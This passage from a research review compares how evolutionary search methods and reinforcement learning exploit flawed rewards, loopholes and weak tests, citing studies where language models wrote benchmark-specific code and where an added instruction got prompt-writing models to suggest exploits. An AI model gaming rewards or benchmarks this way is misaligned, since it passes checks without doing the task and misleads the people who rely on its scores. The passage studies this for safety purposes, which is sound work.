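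GEPA tended to reach a lower reward than reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll noticed that the models writing GEPA's prompts seemed reluctant to suggest exploits, probably because their developers had trained them to behave well. So Biddulph and Carroll added an instruction to look for exploits. In another version, they also showed the prompt-writing models high-scoring answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning. These changes significantly raised the reward in at least one environment.

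Reinforcement learning ran the model roughly 20 to 160 times as often as GEPA, depending on the environment, and made many small changes, while GEPA made a few large ones. GEPA's lower reward could therefore reflect a shorter or cruder search as well as a weaker tendency to exploit quirks. In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules with known loopholes. They gave an evolutionary method and reinforcement learning the same number of attempts and counted how many loopholes each found. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, uses a language model to recombine and mutate earlier proposals.

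| Rule systems | Loopholes found by EvoPrompt | Loopholes found by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Based on real rules | 53% | 61% |
| Invented | 52% | 52% |
| Invented, in fictional worlds | 59% | 52% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that changing a model's weights lets it find loopholes that other searches miss. The other two rows don't support a general advantage for reinforcement learning. However, a language model rated EvoPrompt's proposals as less specific and less feasible than those from reinforcement learning on all three sets, so some of EvoPrompt's discoveries may have been of little use.

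The experiment measured how many loopholes a search found along the way, which is different from how much the final policy relies on them. A search can find ten loopholes and still end with a policy that uses none.

These mixed results are consistent with a theoretical argument in Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares three ways of improving a language model's score: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. A small example shows that each method can favour different behaviour depending on where the scoring error lies. How far a method moves from the original model is therefore not enough to show which method is most vulnerable.

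### Genetic algorithms

The case that evolution is worse than reinforcement learning is strongest for genetic algorithms. Humanoid policies trained with them were less robust to changes in their weights than those trained with TRPO, and plain MAP-Elites kept more policies that had scored well by luck than the version with policy gradients. Elitism can also preserve an exploit that works only with one exact set of parameters. A genetic algorithm is therefore probably more likely than a policy gradient method to end with a fragile or lucky policy. It is plausible that it also relies more on simulator bugs at the same score, but these experiments did not test that.

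### Genetic programming

The audits of GenProg didn't compare it with reinforcement learning, only with other searches, such as random search, which performed much the same. A reinforcement learner choosing among the same edits and rewarded by the same weak tests could have made the same deletions. The evidence therefore gives no reason to think genetic programming is more prone to exploiting weak tests than reinforcement learning.

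### Evolution strategies

Whether evolution strategies are more prone to this than reinforcement learning depends on the exploit. They did better than lightly penalised GRPO on short answers, but worse than several reinforcement learning methods when a walker could earn a bonus by standing still. They should be less likely than reinforcement learning to adopt an exploit that works only with exact weights, and more likely to adopt one that still works when the weights change but depends on exact actions. It is well established that their policies tolerate changed weights on the humanoid task, but this is not evidence that the policies will cope with a new environment.

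### LLM-driven evolution

In LLM-driven evolution, benchmark exploitation depends heavily on the model that writes the candidates. GEPA's models seemed to avoid exploits they could recognise as misconduct. The models in Gallego's study readily wrote special code for the benchmark's problem sizes, which looks like ordinary performance tuning, but that study had no reinforcement learner for comparison. A model's avoidance of recognisable misconduct is easy to override, as Biddulph and Carroll did with an added instruction. It also offers no protection against exploits the model doesn't recognise, such as a kernel that happens to run fast only on evenly spread data.
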